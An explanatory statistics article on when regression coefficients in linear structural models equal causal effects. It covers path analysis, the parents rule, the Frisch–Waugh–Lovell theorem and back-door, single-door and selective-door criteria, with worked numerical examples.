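# Causal effects as regression coefficients in linear structural models: what a feature's coefficient does and does not tell you about a prediction

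## What are a structural coefficient, a regression coefficient and a causal effect?

A linear structural model is a set of equations that describes how variables cause one another. Each equation gives one variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a random error. Biologists, economists, psychologists and sociologists use such models to estimate effects from observational data. Linear regression is more general. It finds the weighted sum of some variables that comes closest to another variable, whether or not they cause it. The two equations look alike, and people who fit regressions often read the coefficients as effects. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, points out that this reading is not valid in general, because regression coefficients are statistical quantities and effects are causal ones.

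The difference matters when someone wants to act on a coefficient. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Intervention Effects from Observational Data*, wanted to know which genes of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* would change its production of riboflavin (vitamin B2) if a biologist knocked them down. They had only observational data on gene activity and riboflavin production. A regression on such data can rank the genes by how much they help to predict production, but it isn't enough on its own to rank them by the effect of a knock-down.

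### Structural equations and their graph

Suppose a variable X has direct causes P₁, P₂ and so on. Its structural equation is

X = b₁·P₁ + b₂·P₂ + … + ε

Each b is a structural coefficient, the amount X changes per unit change in that direct cause while the other direct causes stay fixed. The error ε stands for everything else that affects X. We can leave out constants because they shift averages without changing effects. Unless stated otherwise, the errors of different variables are independent, so no hidden variable affects two of the listed ones.

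*Linear Models* (Pearl, 2013) treats the equals sign in a structural equation as an assignment, as in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left, but not the other way round. For example, a thermometer's reading equals the room temperature plus an error. We can rearrange this equation to write the temperature as the reading minus the error, but raising the reading by holding a thumb to the bulb does not heat the room.

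A causal graph shows which variables appear in which equations. It has one node per variable and an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes. The direct causes of a variable X are called its parents, written pa(X). The graphs here have no cycles, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

Maathuis and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model of four variables, small enough to work through by hand:

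- X2 = ε2
- X1 = 0.8·X2 + ε1
- X3 = 0.8·X2 + ε3
- Y = −X1 + 2·X2 − X3 + ε

The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. ε1 and ε3 have variance 0.36, while ε2 and ε have variance 1. In the graph, X2 has arrows to X1, X3 and Y, and X1 and X3 each have an arrow to Y. The variance of X1 is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and X3 has the same variance, so all three causes of Y vary equally and the sizes of their coefficients can be compared.

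### Interventions and effects

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. The notation do(X = x) means that we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. A randomised trial does the same thing physically, because patients are assigned the drug by coin toss and their health has no effect on who takes it.

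The total effect of X on Y is the change in the expected value of Y per unit change in X, when X is set by intervention. In *Identifying Total Causal Effects in Linear Models under Partial Homoscedasticity*, Strieder and Drton (2024) write it as the derivative d/dx E[Y | do(X = x)]. In a linear model this slope is the same at every x, so it equals the change in the expected value of Y when X is set to x + 1 instead of x.

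An example from Chen and Pearl (2015), in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, shows how to compute it. Attending a better college raises a person's salary directly, through the reputation of the place, and also indirectly, through the qualifications the person gains there. Students who were well qualified beforehand are more likely to get in, and their earlier qualifications carry over into the later ones. With invented numbers, and every variable measured from its average:

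- later qualifications = 2·college + 5·earlier qualifications + error
- salary = 3·college + 4·later qualifications + error

Now suppose we set college quality to x for everyone. Earlier qualifications no longer affect which college anyone attends, and their average is zero, so expected later qualifications are 2x. Expected salary is then 3x + 4·2x = 11x, so the total effect is 11.

To calculate a causal effect, we multiply the structural coefficients along each directed path from cause to outcome, then add the products. Here the direct path from college to salary contributes 3, and the path through later qualifications contributes 2·4 = 8. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) states this rule for any causal linear model without cycles.

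The direct effect is what remains when an intervention also holds every other variable in the model fixed. This blocks every path except the arrow from college to salary, so the direct effect is that arrow's structural coefficient, 3. Chen and Pearl warn that an effect is direct only relative to the variables in the model. If we leave out later qualifications, the path through them merges into the arrow from college to salary, and its coefficient becomes 11, even though nothing in the world has changed.

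For larger models the path rule has a compact matrix form. The structural coefficients form a matrix B, whose entry in row j and column i is the coefficient of variable i in the equation for variable j. The system is X = BX + ε, where X is now the vector of all the variables, and its solution is X = (I − B)⁻¹ε, where I is the identity matrix. The entry of (I − B)⁻¹ in row j and column i is the total effect of variable i on variable j.

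To see why, expand the inverse as a series:

(I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …

The entries of B cover paths of one arrow. The entry of B² from i to j is the coefficient from i to k times the coefficient from k to j, summed over every intermediate variable k, so there is one product for each two-arrow path. The entries of B³ are the same kind of sum over three-arrow paths, and so on. In a graph without cycles the series stops, because no directed path can have more arrows than the number of variables minus one. *A matrix algebra for graphical statistical models* (2024) extends the identity to graphs with cycles, where the series never ends and converges only if the system is stable.

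In *Algebraic Problems in Structural Equation Modeling*, Drton (2016) writes out such an inverse for four variables. Let V1 cause V2 with coefficient p and V3 with coefficient q, let V2 cause V3 with coefficient r, and let V3 cause V4 with coefficient s. Two directed paths lead from V1 to V4. The path V1 → V3 → V4 gives the term q·s in B², and the path V1 → V2 → V3 → V4 gives the term p·r·s in B³. B⁴ is zero, so the total effect of V1 on V4 is q·s + p·r·s.

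The entries of the inverse multiply errors, so strictly they give the response to a unit shift in the error of variable i, whereas do() replaces the equation of variable i. The two responses are equal because a unit shift in the error raises variable i by exactly one, and do() removes only the arrows into variable i, which are not on any directed path that starts from i.

### Wright's path analysis

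The practice of multiplying coefficients along arrows comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who invented path analysis in 1918, according to *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024). In a 1920 paper, Wright used it to estimate how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat colours came from heredity and how much from environment. For a randomly mating group, he attributed 42.2% to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities of development, with very little left for the environment.

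Wright's general account followed in a 1921 paper. *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation* (2016) reprints its opening. Wright objected that a correlation "gives merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". Path analysis separates the contributions of these paths. For standardised variables, the correlation between two variables is the sum of the products of path coefficients along each path connecting them, including paths through a shared cause. A total effect includes only the directed paths from one variable to the other, and this difference causes most of the problems with reading correlations as effects.

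Wright's method required the researcher to supply the causal knowledge in the diagram, and he did not claim that it could infer causes from correlations alone. Few statisticians adopted the method at the time, and social scientists rediscovered it several decades later.

### Regression coefficients

A regression coefficient is the number that least squares gives a variable in a stated regression. It is easiest to define for the whole population, before any question of sampling error comes in. Take an outcome Y and some regressors, and choose the constant and the coefficients that make the expected squared difference between Y and the weighted sum as small as possible. With a single regressor X the answer is

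Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

With several regressors, stacked in a vector x that includes a 1 for the constant, the vector of regression coefficients is E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xY], provided that the inverse exists. These formulas contain only averages, which can be estimated precisely with enough data. The least-squares residual has zero correlation with every regressor by construction, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that this split of Y into a fitted part and a residual holds "without any modeling assumption". *Models as Approximations I* (2014) treats the coefficients as features of the joint distribution of the data, which describe the best linear approximation to Y even when the true average of Y given x is not linear in x.

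Two models can have the same regression coefficient but different structural coefficients. In the first model, X is normal with variance 1 and Y = 0.8·X + error, with an error variance of 0.36. In the second, Y is normal with variance 1 and X = 0.8·Y + error, with the same error variance. In both models, X and Y have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. If the errors are normal, the two joint distributions are therefore identical, and the models cannot be distinguished with any amount of data on X and Y. The regression coefficient of Y on X is 0.8 in both models, but the total effect of X on Y is 0.8 in the first and zero in the second.

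The two models differ in the direction of an arrow, and that direction is an assumption about the world. Maathuis and colleagues quote Pearl for the general principle that a relationship is an association if the joint distribution is enough to define it, and causal otherwise, so a causal conclusion needs a causal premise.

In a single fitted regression, some coefficients can equal causal effects while others reflect only associations. In a fuller version of the college example, Chen and Pearl add the strength of a student's application, which depends on earlier qualifications and is the only direct cause of which college the student attends. In a regression of salary on college quality and application strength, the coefficient on college quality equals the total effect of college, because the regression includes the cause and its one parent. The coefficient on application strength is generally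 not zero, even though application strength has no direct effect on salary. The earlier qualifications that strengthen an application also raise later salary, and the coefficient reflects that association. The coefficients of a linear predictive model fitted by least squares can be mixed in the same way, whichever features its builder chose to include.

The model of Maathuis and colleagues has normal errors. Every variable is then a weighted sum of normal errors, so all the variables are jointly normal and the average of any one of them given any others is exactly linear. A regression coefficient is therefore the true slope of a conditional average. Without normality, this can fail even when every structural equation is linear. For example, let X be +1 or −1 with equal chances, and let Y be X plus a standard normal error. The average of Y given X is a straight line, but the average of X given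 Y is tanh(Y), an S-shaped curve that flattens out at +1 and −1. The path rule does not require normal errors, and Shimokawa accordingly defines direct, indirect and total effects without assuming any distribution for the errors.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The difference between a regression coefficient and a causal effect depends on which other variables connect the feature to the outcome, and on which of those variables are in the regression. Three of the positions these variables can occupy in the graph have names.

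A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, ice cream sales and drownings are correlated because people buy more ice cream and swim more in hot weather. Chen and Pearl note that the correlation vanishes among days of equal temperature.

Drton gives the size of the distortion for a case where the confounder goes unmeasured. Researchers regress babies' birth weight on the number of cigarettes their mothers smoked, and some background factor U, perhaps a socio-economic one, affects both. The regression coefficient is then

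b + u₁·u₂·Var(U) / Var(smoking)

where b is the structural coefficient of smoking on birth weight, and u₁ and u₂ are the coefficients of U on smoking and on birth weight. If U stands for poverty, and poverty increases smoking and lowers birth weight, the second term is negative and the regression overstates the harm that smoking does. It disappears only if U leaves one of the two variables alone (or does not vary).

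A mediator is a variable on a directed path from cause to outcome, and it carries part of the effect. For example, college affects salary partly through later qualifications. Comparing graduates with equal later qualifications leaves out that part of the effect.

A collider is a variable that two others on a path both cause. Suppose that height and education each raise salary but are unrelated to each other. If you learn that a short person earns a high salary, you have reason to guess that the person is well educated. Among people with the same salary, then, height and education are negatively correlated, though neither affects the other. With all three variables scaled to variance 1 and structural coefficients a and b into salary, Chen and Pearl compute the covariance of height and education given salary as −a·b. If both coefficients are 0.5, the covariance is −0.25.

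Whether a variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider depends on the pair of variables or the path being considered. In the model of Maathuis and colleagues, X2 is a confounder of X1 and Y, X1 is a mediator between X2 and Y, and Y is a collider on the path from X1 to X3.

### Units and standardisation

The size of any of these coefficients depends on the units. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The coefficient is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles. All three describe the same line, so the size of a coefficient alone is not evidence of the feature's importance.

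The usual remedy is to measure each variable in its own standard deviations. Multiplying a structural coefficient by the standard deviation of the cause and dividing by that of the effect gives a coefficient with no units (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025, *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*). *Suggested guidelines in reporting results from mediation analysis, standardized or unstandardized?* favours standardised coefficients for finding the strongest of several predictors.

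A standardised coefficient, however, also depends on how much the cause varies. Take Y = 2·X + error, with an error variance of 1. If X has a standard deviation of 1, the standardised coefficient is 2/√5, or about 0.89. In a population where X has half that standard deviation, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though a one-unit increase in X still raises Y by 2. Yes-or-no variables raise a smaller problem. An evenly split one has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a change of one standard deviation is only half the step from no to yes. Gelman proposes dividing numeric variables by two standard deviations to make their coefficients comparable with those of yes-or-no variables.

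Gelman also says that rescaling does not solve problems of causality. In the two models with opposite arrows, X and Y already have variance 1, but the coefficient of 0.8 is an effect of X on Y in only one of them.

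## Why does regressing on a cause and its parents give the total effect?

In the college example, the regression of salary on college quality and application strength gave the total effect of college, because application strength is the only parent of college quality. The same recipe works for every cause in a linear structural model. Maathuis and colleagues state it with two cases:

- If Y is not a parent of X, the total effect of X on Y is the coefficient of X in the regression of Y on X and pa(X).
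- If Y is a parent of X, the total effect is zero and there is no regression to run.

We can call this the parents rule. The second case holds because the graph has no cycles. If Y causes X directly, X cannot affect Y, because a directed path from X to Y would complete a cycle. The rule treats this case separately because Y would otherwise appear on both sides of the regression. Dropping Y from the right-hand side would give the wrong answer. In the earlier two-variable model where Y causes X, regressing Y on X gives a coefficient of 0.8, although the effect is zero.

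The same regression works when Y is a more distant cause of X. Suppose Y affects X only through a mediator M, which is X's only parent. In the regression of Y on X and M, the coefficient on X is zero, which is correct because X has no effect on Y.

If X has no parents, the rule reduces to regressing Y on X alone. This is why researchers can analyse a randomised trial by comparing the average outcomes of the groups.

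The rule requires much less knowledge than adding up paths. In the early days of path analysis, researchers estimated every coefficient along the causal paths and then summed the products (Pearl, 2017, *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*). *Estimating the Effect of Joint Interventions from Observational Data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) gives an example with six variables, in which four directed paths lead from the cause to the outcome. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives 0.99, 0.264, 0.176 and 0.06, which add up to a total effect of 1.49, but this calculation uses seven structural coefficients. Because the cause has only one parent, we can instead regress the outcome on the cause and that parent, and the cause's coefficient is 1.49. We don't need to measure the variables in between, or even know what they are.

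### The rule in the four-variable model

In the model of Maathuis and colleagues, X1 = 0.8·X2 + ε1, X3 = 0.8·X2 + ε3 and Y = −X1 + 2·X2 − X3 + ε.

We start with X2, which has three directed paths to Y. The direct path contributes 2, and the paths through X1 and X3 contribute 0.8·(−1) = −0.8 each. The total effect is therefore 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4. To check this against the parents rule, we substitute the equations for X1 and X3 into the equation for Y:

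Y = −(0.8·X2 + ε1) + 2·X2 − (0.8·X2 + ε3) + ε = 0.4·X2 − ε1 − ε3 + ε

X2 has no parents, so by the rule we regress Y on X2 alone. The three errors are independent of X2, and the regression coefficient is 0.4.

Next we take X1. Its only directed path to Y is the arrow between them, so its total effect is −1. Its only parent is X2, so the rule calls for a regression of Y on X1 and X2. Substituting for X3 alone gives

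Y = −X1 + 2·X2 − (0.8·X2 + ε3) + ε = −X1 + 1.2·X2 − ε3 + ε

The remaining errors are independent of X1 and X2, so the regression coefficients are −1 for X1 and 1.2 for X2. The coefficient of X1 is its total effect, but the total effect of X2 is 0.4. The rule covers only the coefficient of the variable whose parents we included.

If we leave out the parent and regress Y on X1 alone, the result is very different. The covariance of X1 with X2 is 0.8, and its covariance with X3 is 0.8·0.8 = 0.64. Hence

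Cov(X1, Y) = −1 + 2·0.8 − 0.64 = −0.04

Since X1 has variance 1, the slope is also −0.04. A reader of this regression would conclude that X1 hardly matters, even though raising it by one unit lowers Y by one unit. High values of X1 tend to occur with high values of X2, which raise Y by other routes and almost cancel the effect of X1 in the slope. X3 has the same coefficients in the model as X1, so its total effect is also −1, and the slope from regressing Y on X3 alone is −0.04.

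### A proof for normal errors

The proof by Maathuis and colleagues starts from a formula that does not require linear equations. The lecture notes *Chapter 8 Causal Inference* derive it in a few lines. Let f stand for a probability density, write pa for the values of X's parents, and let W be all the variables other than X, Y and these parents. In a causal graph with independent errors, the joint density is a product with one factor per variable, namely the density of that variable given its parents. The intervention do(X = x) removes the factor for X and leaves the others alone:

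f(y, pa, w | do(x)) = f(y, x, pa, w) / f(x | pa)

We can also write the numerator as f(y, w | x, pa)·f(x | pa)·f(pa). The middle factor cancels. Integrating over w then gives

f(y | do(x)) = ∫ f(y | x, pa)·f(pa) dpa

We find the distribution of Y for each combination of x and the parents' values, then average over the parents' distribution in the whole population. If we only observed that X = x, we would instead average over f(pa | x), the distribution of the parents among cases with this value of X.

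An invented example in *Chapter 8 Causal Inference* shows how preventing smoking differs from observing non-smokers. A group of 64 people contains equal numbers of men and women. Of the 8 men who don't smoke, 2 have lung damage, and of the 24 women who don't smoke, 3 do. If nobody smoked, the group would still be half men and half women. So if sex is the only common cause of smoking and lung damage, we should weight the men's and women's non-smoking rates equally. The average of 2/8 and 3/24 is 3/16, or 12 cases in the group. The rate among all non-smokers, 5/32, would give only 10 cases, because most non-smokers are women, who have the lower rate.

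The rest of the proof uses normality. If all the variables are jointly normal, the average of Y given X and its parents is linear:

E(Y | x, pa) = γ₀ + γ·x + δᵀpa

Here δ is the vector of coefficients on the parents. Because this conditional average is linear, least squares recovers it exactly, and γ is the coefficient of X in the regression of Y on X and pa(X). Averaging over the parents gives

E[Y | do(X = x)] = γ₀ + γ·x + δᵀE[pa]

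The last term does not depend on x. The derivative with respect to x, which is the total effect, is therefore γ.

In the four-variable model, the average of Y given X1 = x and X2 is −x + 1.2·X2. If we intervene to set X1 to x, X2 keeps its population average of zero, so the expected value of Y is −x, which gives the total effect of −1. If we only observe X1 = x, the expected value of X2 is 0.8·x, so the expected value of Y is −x + 0.96·x = −0.04·x, which gives the misleading slope of −0.04.

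### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

A second proof does not assume normal errors. It relies on a theorem about regression that involves no causal ideas. By this theorem, we can find the coefficient on X in a regression of Y on X and some other variables Z in two steps. First we regress X on Z and keep the residual X̃, the part of X that Z does not predict linearly. Then we regress Y on X̃ alone, and the slope is the coefficient we want.

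To prove this, we write the full regression as Y = β·X + cᵀZ + e, leaving out the constant, and take the covariance of each term with X̃:

Cov(X̃, Y) = β·Cov(X̃, X) + cᵀCov(X̃, Z) + Cov(X̃, e)

The term with Z is zero, because a least-squares residual has zero correlation with the regressors. The last term is zero because X̃ is a combination of X and Z, and e is uncorrelated with both. Finally, X equals X̃ plus a combination of Z, so Cov(X̃, X) = Var(X̃). This leaves

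β = Cov(X̃, Y) / Var(X̃)

Textbooks often describe the theorem as a regression of residuals on residuals, because we can also replace Y with Ỹ, its residual from a regression on Z. The coefficient stays the same because the part we remove from Y is a linear combination of Z and therefore uncorrelated with X̃. *A First Course in Causal Inference* stresses that taking the residual of X is crucial but taking the residual of Y is not.

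In the four-variable model, we get the wrong slope if we take the residual of Y on X2 but leave X1 as it is. The residual of Y is −ε1 − ε3 + ε. Its covariance with the raw X1 is −0.36, and X1 has variance 1, so the slope is −0.36. If we instead use the residual of X1 on X2, which is ε1 with variance 0.36, the slope is −0.36/0.36 = −1, whether or not we also take the residual of Y.

Econometricians name the theorem after Frisch and Waugh (1933) and Lovell (1963). *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces it in statistics back to Yule (1907). The theorem follows from linear algebra alone, without assumptions about how the data arose, so it holds for both sample and population coefficients. However, the usual formula for standard errors gives values that are too small in the residual regression, because it ignores the degrees of freedom used up by the regression on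 Z. The robust (Eicker–Huber–White) standard errors are the same in the full and residual regressions if neither includes a degrees-of-freedom correction.

Algebraically, the coefficient on X in a multiple regression is the slope of Y on the residual from regressing X on the other regressors, Z. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) contrasts this with the common reading of the coefficient as the change in Y when X changes and other conditions stay the same. The slope has a causal meaning if the residual is a part of X that varies independently of the other influences on Y. Using the parents of X as Z makes this true.

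### A proof without normal errors

Let θ be the total effect of X on Y, and suppose Y is not a parent of X. The proof has three steps.

First, we find the residual from regressing X on its parents. In its structural equation, X is a weighted sum of its parents plus its own error ε_X. Each parent is a weighted sum of its own error and the errors of its ancestors. X is not one of those ancestors, because the graph has no cycles, so ε_X is uncorrelated with every parent. The structural equation is therefore also the least-squares regression of X on its parents, and its residual is ε_X.

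Second, we split Y into two parts. We start with the equation for Y and keep replacing variables by their own equations, but leave X as it is wherever it appears. At the end only X and errors remain:

Y = θ·X + R

The coefficient on X is θ, because the substitutions add one product of coefficients for each directed path from X to Y. The remainder R is a weighted sum of errors that does not include ε_X, because ε_X occurs only in the equation for X, which we never used. Shimokawa proves a general version of this expansion. The expansion uses only substitution, so it requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors.

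Third, we compute the slope of Y on the residual. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient of X in the regression of Y on X and its parents is Cov(ε_X, Y) / Var(ε_X). The numerator is

Cov(ε_X, Y) = θ·Cov(ε_X, X) + Cov(ε_X, R) = θ·Var(ε_X) + 0

Dividing by Var(ε_X) leaves θ, which completes the proof.

For X1 in the four-variable model, the split is Y = −X1 + 1.2·ε2 − ε3 + ε. Dividing the covariance of ε1 with Y (−0.36) by the variance of ε1 (0.36) again gives −1.

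This proof also explains why the parents are good variables to control for. Some of the variation in X comes from its parents, which may also affect Y by other routes. The rest comes from ε_X, which affects Y only through X and is unrelated to the other influences on Y. The regression estimates the effect using only the variation from ε_X, which resembles what an experimenter would create by changing X at random. If X is an exact linear function of its parents, Var(ε_X) is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

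With errors that are not normal, the average of Y given X and its parents can be a curve, and the rule still holds. Suppose C is +1 or −1 with equal chances, and let

- P = C + ε_P
- X = P + ε_X
- Y = X + C + ε_Y

where the errors are standard normal. The only parent of X is P. The average of Y given X and P is X + tanh(P), by the same calculation as in the earlier example of an S-shaped curve. A linear regression cannot reproduce this curve, and fits X + 0.5·P instead. But the coefficient on X is exactly 1, which is its total effect. The same happens in any linear structural model with independent errors. The average is always θ·X plus some function of the parents, so only the dependence on the parents can bend.

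Maathuis and colleagues derived the rule for normal variables, and Nandy and colleagues proved it for arbitrary error distributions. The second proof is shorter than the one above, but it takes the normal case as given. The total effect depends only on the structural coefficients. The regression coefficient depends only on the covariance matrix of the variables, and therefore only on the structural coefficients and error variances. Replacing the errors in any linear model with normal errors of the same variances therefore changes neither quantity. The two are equal in the normal model, so they are also equal in the original.

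*Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* credits this result to Nandy and colleagues and extends it from the parents to every valid adjustment set. The paper stresses that the result holds even if the regression is misspecified, so the outcome's true average may be a curved function of the regressors and the spread of the residuals may vary. In one of its simulations, all errors were uniformly distributed and the spread of the residuals clearly changed with X. The true total effect was 1, and the estimates averaged 1.01 over 1,000 samples of 1,000 points each. The parents rule is a special case of a broader linear result, which Shimokawa traces to work by Pearl and by Spirtes and colleagues in 1998.

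### What each premise does

The parents rule depends on five assumptions: the graph has no cycles, the errors are independent, the equations are linear, the regression includes the correct parents of X, and an intervention on X leaves the other equations unchanged.

Without cycles, ε_X cannot affect X's parents, and X cannot affect Y when Y is one of those parents. Neither holds when X and Y affect each other, as in X = c·Y + ε_X and Y = a·X + ε_Y. Setting X to x removes the first equation and leaves Y = a·x + ε_Y. The total effect is therefore a, but the rule would give zero because Y is a parent of X.

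Independent errors make ε_X uncorrelated with the parents and with the remainder R. The second proof needs only this lack of correlation, and correlations among the errors of other variables do no harm. If ε_X is correlated with R but still uncorrelated with the parents, the coefficient becomes

θ + Cov(ε_X, R) / Var(ε_X)

For example, suppose a hidden variable gives ε1 and ε a covariance of 0.18 in the four-variable model. The coefficient on X1 is then −1 + 0.18/0.36 = −0.5, only half the true effect, even though the regression includes the correct parent. Pearl works through a three-variable model of this kind and concludes that regression cannot identify the effect. (Pearl gives the bias as the covariance of the two errors, but the exact term is that covariance divided by the variance of X's error.)

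Linearity makes the total effect a single number, and it means that a linear regression of X on its parents leaves only X's own error as the residual. Suppose instead that X = P² + ε_X and Y = P² + ε_Y, where P is standard normal and both errors have variance 1. X has no effect on Y. But P² is uncorrelated with P, so a linear regression of X on P leaves all of P² in the residual, and the coefficient on X in the regression of Y on X and P is 2/3.

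The residual of X equals ε_X only when the regression includes the correct parents. Leaving out X2 gave a slope of −0.04 for X1 instead of −1. Omitting a parent does no harm if it is uncorrelated with the other parents and with the remainder R, because it then adds variation that is as useful as ε_X. Omitting a parent that affects Y only through X can still do harm, since one of that parent's own causes may affect Y by another route. Other adjustment sets can also give the total effect, but checking them takes more knowledge of the graph. Nandy and colleagues point out that the rule requires knowing only the parents of X. When the parents are unknown, several candidate sets often fit the data, and these can give different coefficients.

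Both proofs assume that setting X leaves the other equations unchanged. In the first proof, this allows us to delete the factor for X and keep the rest. In the second, it allows us to treat θ, computed from the present coefficients, as the change in Y that would follow from setting X. Nandy and colleagues call such equations autonomous. *Chapter 8 Causal Inference* notes that researchers have to justify the assumption in each application. It could fail in the college example, where part of the effect on salary comes from a college's reputation. If a government sent every student to a highly regarded college, employers might stop paying extra for the name, and the coefficient from past data would overstate the gain.

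The rule also covers only one intervention at a time. In the six-variable example, Nandy and colleagues consider setting both the cause and one of the mediators. Three of the four directed paths run through that mediator, so the effect of the cause falls from 1.49 to 0.99. They checked all 16 regressions of the outcome on the cause and some subset of the other four variables, and none gives the cause a coefficient of 0.99. We can still get the answer by applying the parents rule several times. The total effect of the cause on the mediator is 1.25, and that of the mediator on the outcome is 0.4. Subtracting their product from the original effect gives 1.49 − 1.25·0.4 = 0.99.

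## What does each coefficient mean when other variables are in the regression?

The parents rule requires a separate regression for each cause, but people more often put all the available variables into one regression and read every coefficient from it. In the four-variable model, this means regressing Y on X1, X2 and X3 together. The structural equation is Y = −X1 + 2·X2 − X3 + ε, and ε is independent of all three regressors, so the regression coefficients are −1, 2 and −1.

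X2 has the largest coefficient but the smallest total effect, 0.4. Maathuis and colleagues also give a model in which X1, X2 and X3 are unchanged but Y = X1 + X3 + ε. In that model, the full regression gives X2 a coefficient of zero, although X2 has the largest total effect, 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

| | Coefficient in the full regression | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| First model: X1 | −1 | −1 |
| First model: X2 | 2 | 0.4 |
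| First model: X3 | −1 | −1 |
| Second model: X1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second model: X2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Second model: X3 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ for X2 because X1 and X3 are mediators between X2 and Y. In the first model, X2's coefficient is 0.4 on its own, 1.2 after adding X1 to the regression, and 2 after also adding X3. Each mediator carries an effect of −0.8, and including it removes that effect from X2's coefficient. In the second model, the coefficient falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and then to zero. X1 and X3 affect Y only directly, so their direct and total effects are equal.

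Both columns are correct, but they describe different interventions. In the first model, raising X2 by one unit raises Y by 0.4 if we let X1 and X3 respond, and by 2 if we hold them fixed. A biologist who knocks down a gene usually can't hold the other genes fixed, so the total effect is the better guide for choosing a gene.

Adding a regressor does not always remove part of an effect. Including the confounder X2 corrects the coefficient on X1, and adding X3 after that changes nothing. We have to know where a variable is in the graph to predict how adding it will change the coefficients.

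### The back-door and single-door criteria

A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of regressors Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

- Z contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there.
- The path has a collider, and Z contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants (the variables it affects, directly or indirectly).

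If Z blocks every path between X and Y, the coefficient on X in the regression of Y on X and Z is zero.

A back-door path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X. These paths can create correlation between X and Y that is not due to the effect of X on Y. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. The coefficient on X in a linear regression of Y on X and Z is then the total effect of X on Y.

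The college example has this graph:

- earlier qualifications → application strength → college
- earlier qualifications → later qualifications
- college → later qualifications → salary
- college → salary

The only back-door path from college to salary is college ← application strength ← earlier qualifications → later qualifications → salary. Application strength and earlier qualifications each block this path, so adding either one to the regression makes the coefficient on college equal its total effect, 11. The choice between them affects only the precision of the estimate. Later qualifications would also block the path, but the back-door criterion excludes them because they are a descendant of college. If the regressors are college and later qualifications, the coefficient on college is its direct effect, 3.

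The parents rule is a special case of the back-door criterion, because the parents of X satisfy the criterion whenever Y is not one of them. Every back-door path starts by going from X to one of its parents. That parent's arrow points to X, so the parent is not a collider on the path, and adjusting for it blocks the path.

The single-door criterion is the corresponding condition for direct effects. Z must contain no descendant of Y and must block every path between X and Y except the arrow from X to Y. The coefficient on X is then the structural coefficient on that arrow. Pearl notes that Z usually has to include descendants of X, because only they can block the indirect effects.

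*The Single-Door Criterion*, a page from the makers of the causal-graph program DAGitty, uses a graph with three arrows: X → M, M → Y and X → Y. If we regress Y on both X and M, the coefficient of X is its direct effect on Y, and the coefficient of M is its effect on Y. To get the effect of X on M, we regress M on X alone. The only other path between X and M is X → Y ← M, which stays blocked if we leave Y out, because Y is a collider.

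Suppose we add Y anyway, with M = X + ε_M and Y = X + M + ε_Y, where X and both errors have variance 1. Regressing M on X alone gives X a coefficient of 1, which is its true effect. Regressing M on X and Y gives Y a coefficient of 0.5 and X a coefficient of 0. A modeller who wanted only to predict M would include Y because it is a good predictor, but anyone who then read the coefficients as effects would wrongly conclude that X has no effect on M.

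### The selective-door criterion

In the regression of Y on X1 and X2, X2 has a coefficient of 1.2, which neither criterion covers. It is the sum of the direct effect of 2 and the effect of −0.8 through X3, and it omits the effect through X1. It lies between the total effect of 0.4 and the direct effect.

Shimokawa gives a general condition for coefficients of this kind. The quantity of interest is the controlled total effect, which is the sum of the products of coefficients along all directed paths from X to Y that avoid the other regressors. It is the change in Y per unit of intervention on X when a further intervention holds the other regressors fixed. The regression coefficient on X equals this effect if the regression meets the selective-door criterion, which has two conditions:

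- The other regressors block every back-door path from X to Y.
- If X affects another regressor W along a directed path that the remaining regressors leave open, then the regressors other than W block every back-door path from W to Y.

For X2 in the regression on X1 and X2, the first condition holds because no arrow points into X2. X2 affects X1, so we also have to check the back-door paths from X1 to Y. They all run through X2, which is in the regression, so the second condition holds too. The coefficient of X2 is therefore the controlled total effect of 1.2.

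If none of the other regressors is a descendant of X, the second condition has nothing to rule out, and the criterion reduces to the back-door criterion. The single-door criterion is also a special case. The new criterion covers further cases, and Shimokawa begins with one where only a mediator can remove the confounding. We can build a similar case from a hidden variable U, with all errors and U having variance 1:

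- X = U + error
- M1 = X + U + error
- M2 = 2·X + error
- Y = 3·M1 + M2 + error

The total effect of X on Y is 3 + 2 = 5. Regressing Y on X alone gives 6.5, because U raises both X and M1. No regression on the observed variables can correct this without including M1, which carries part of the effect. Regressing Y on X and M1 gives X a coefficient of 2, which correctly estimates the effect through M2 but not the total effect.

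Shimokawa proves that the criterion is also necessary for almost all parameter values. The difference between the coefficient and the controlled total effect is a ratio of polynomials in the structural coefficients and the error variances and covariances. If a regression fails the criterion, this difference is nonzero for some parameter values. The numerator can then be zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve in a plane, so the coefficient equals the effect only if the biases cancel exactly.

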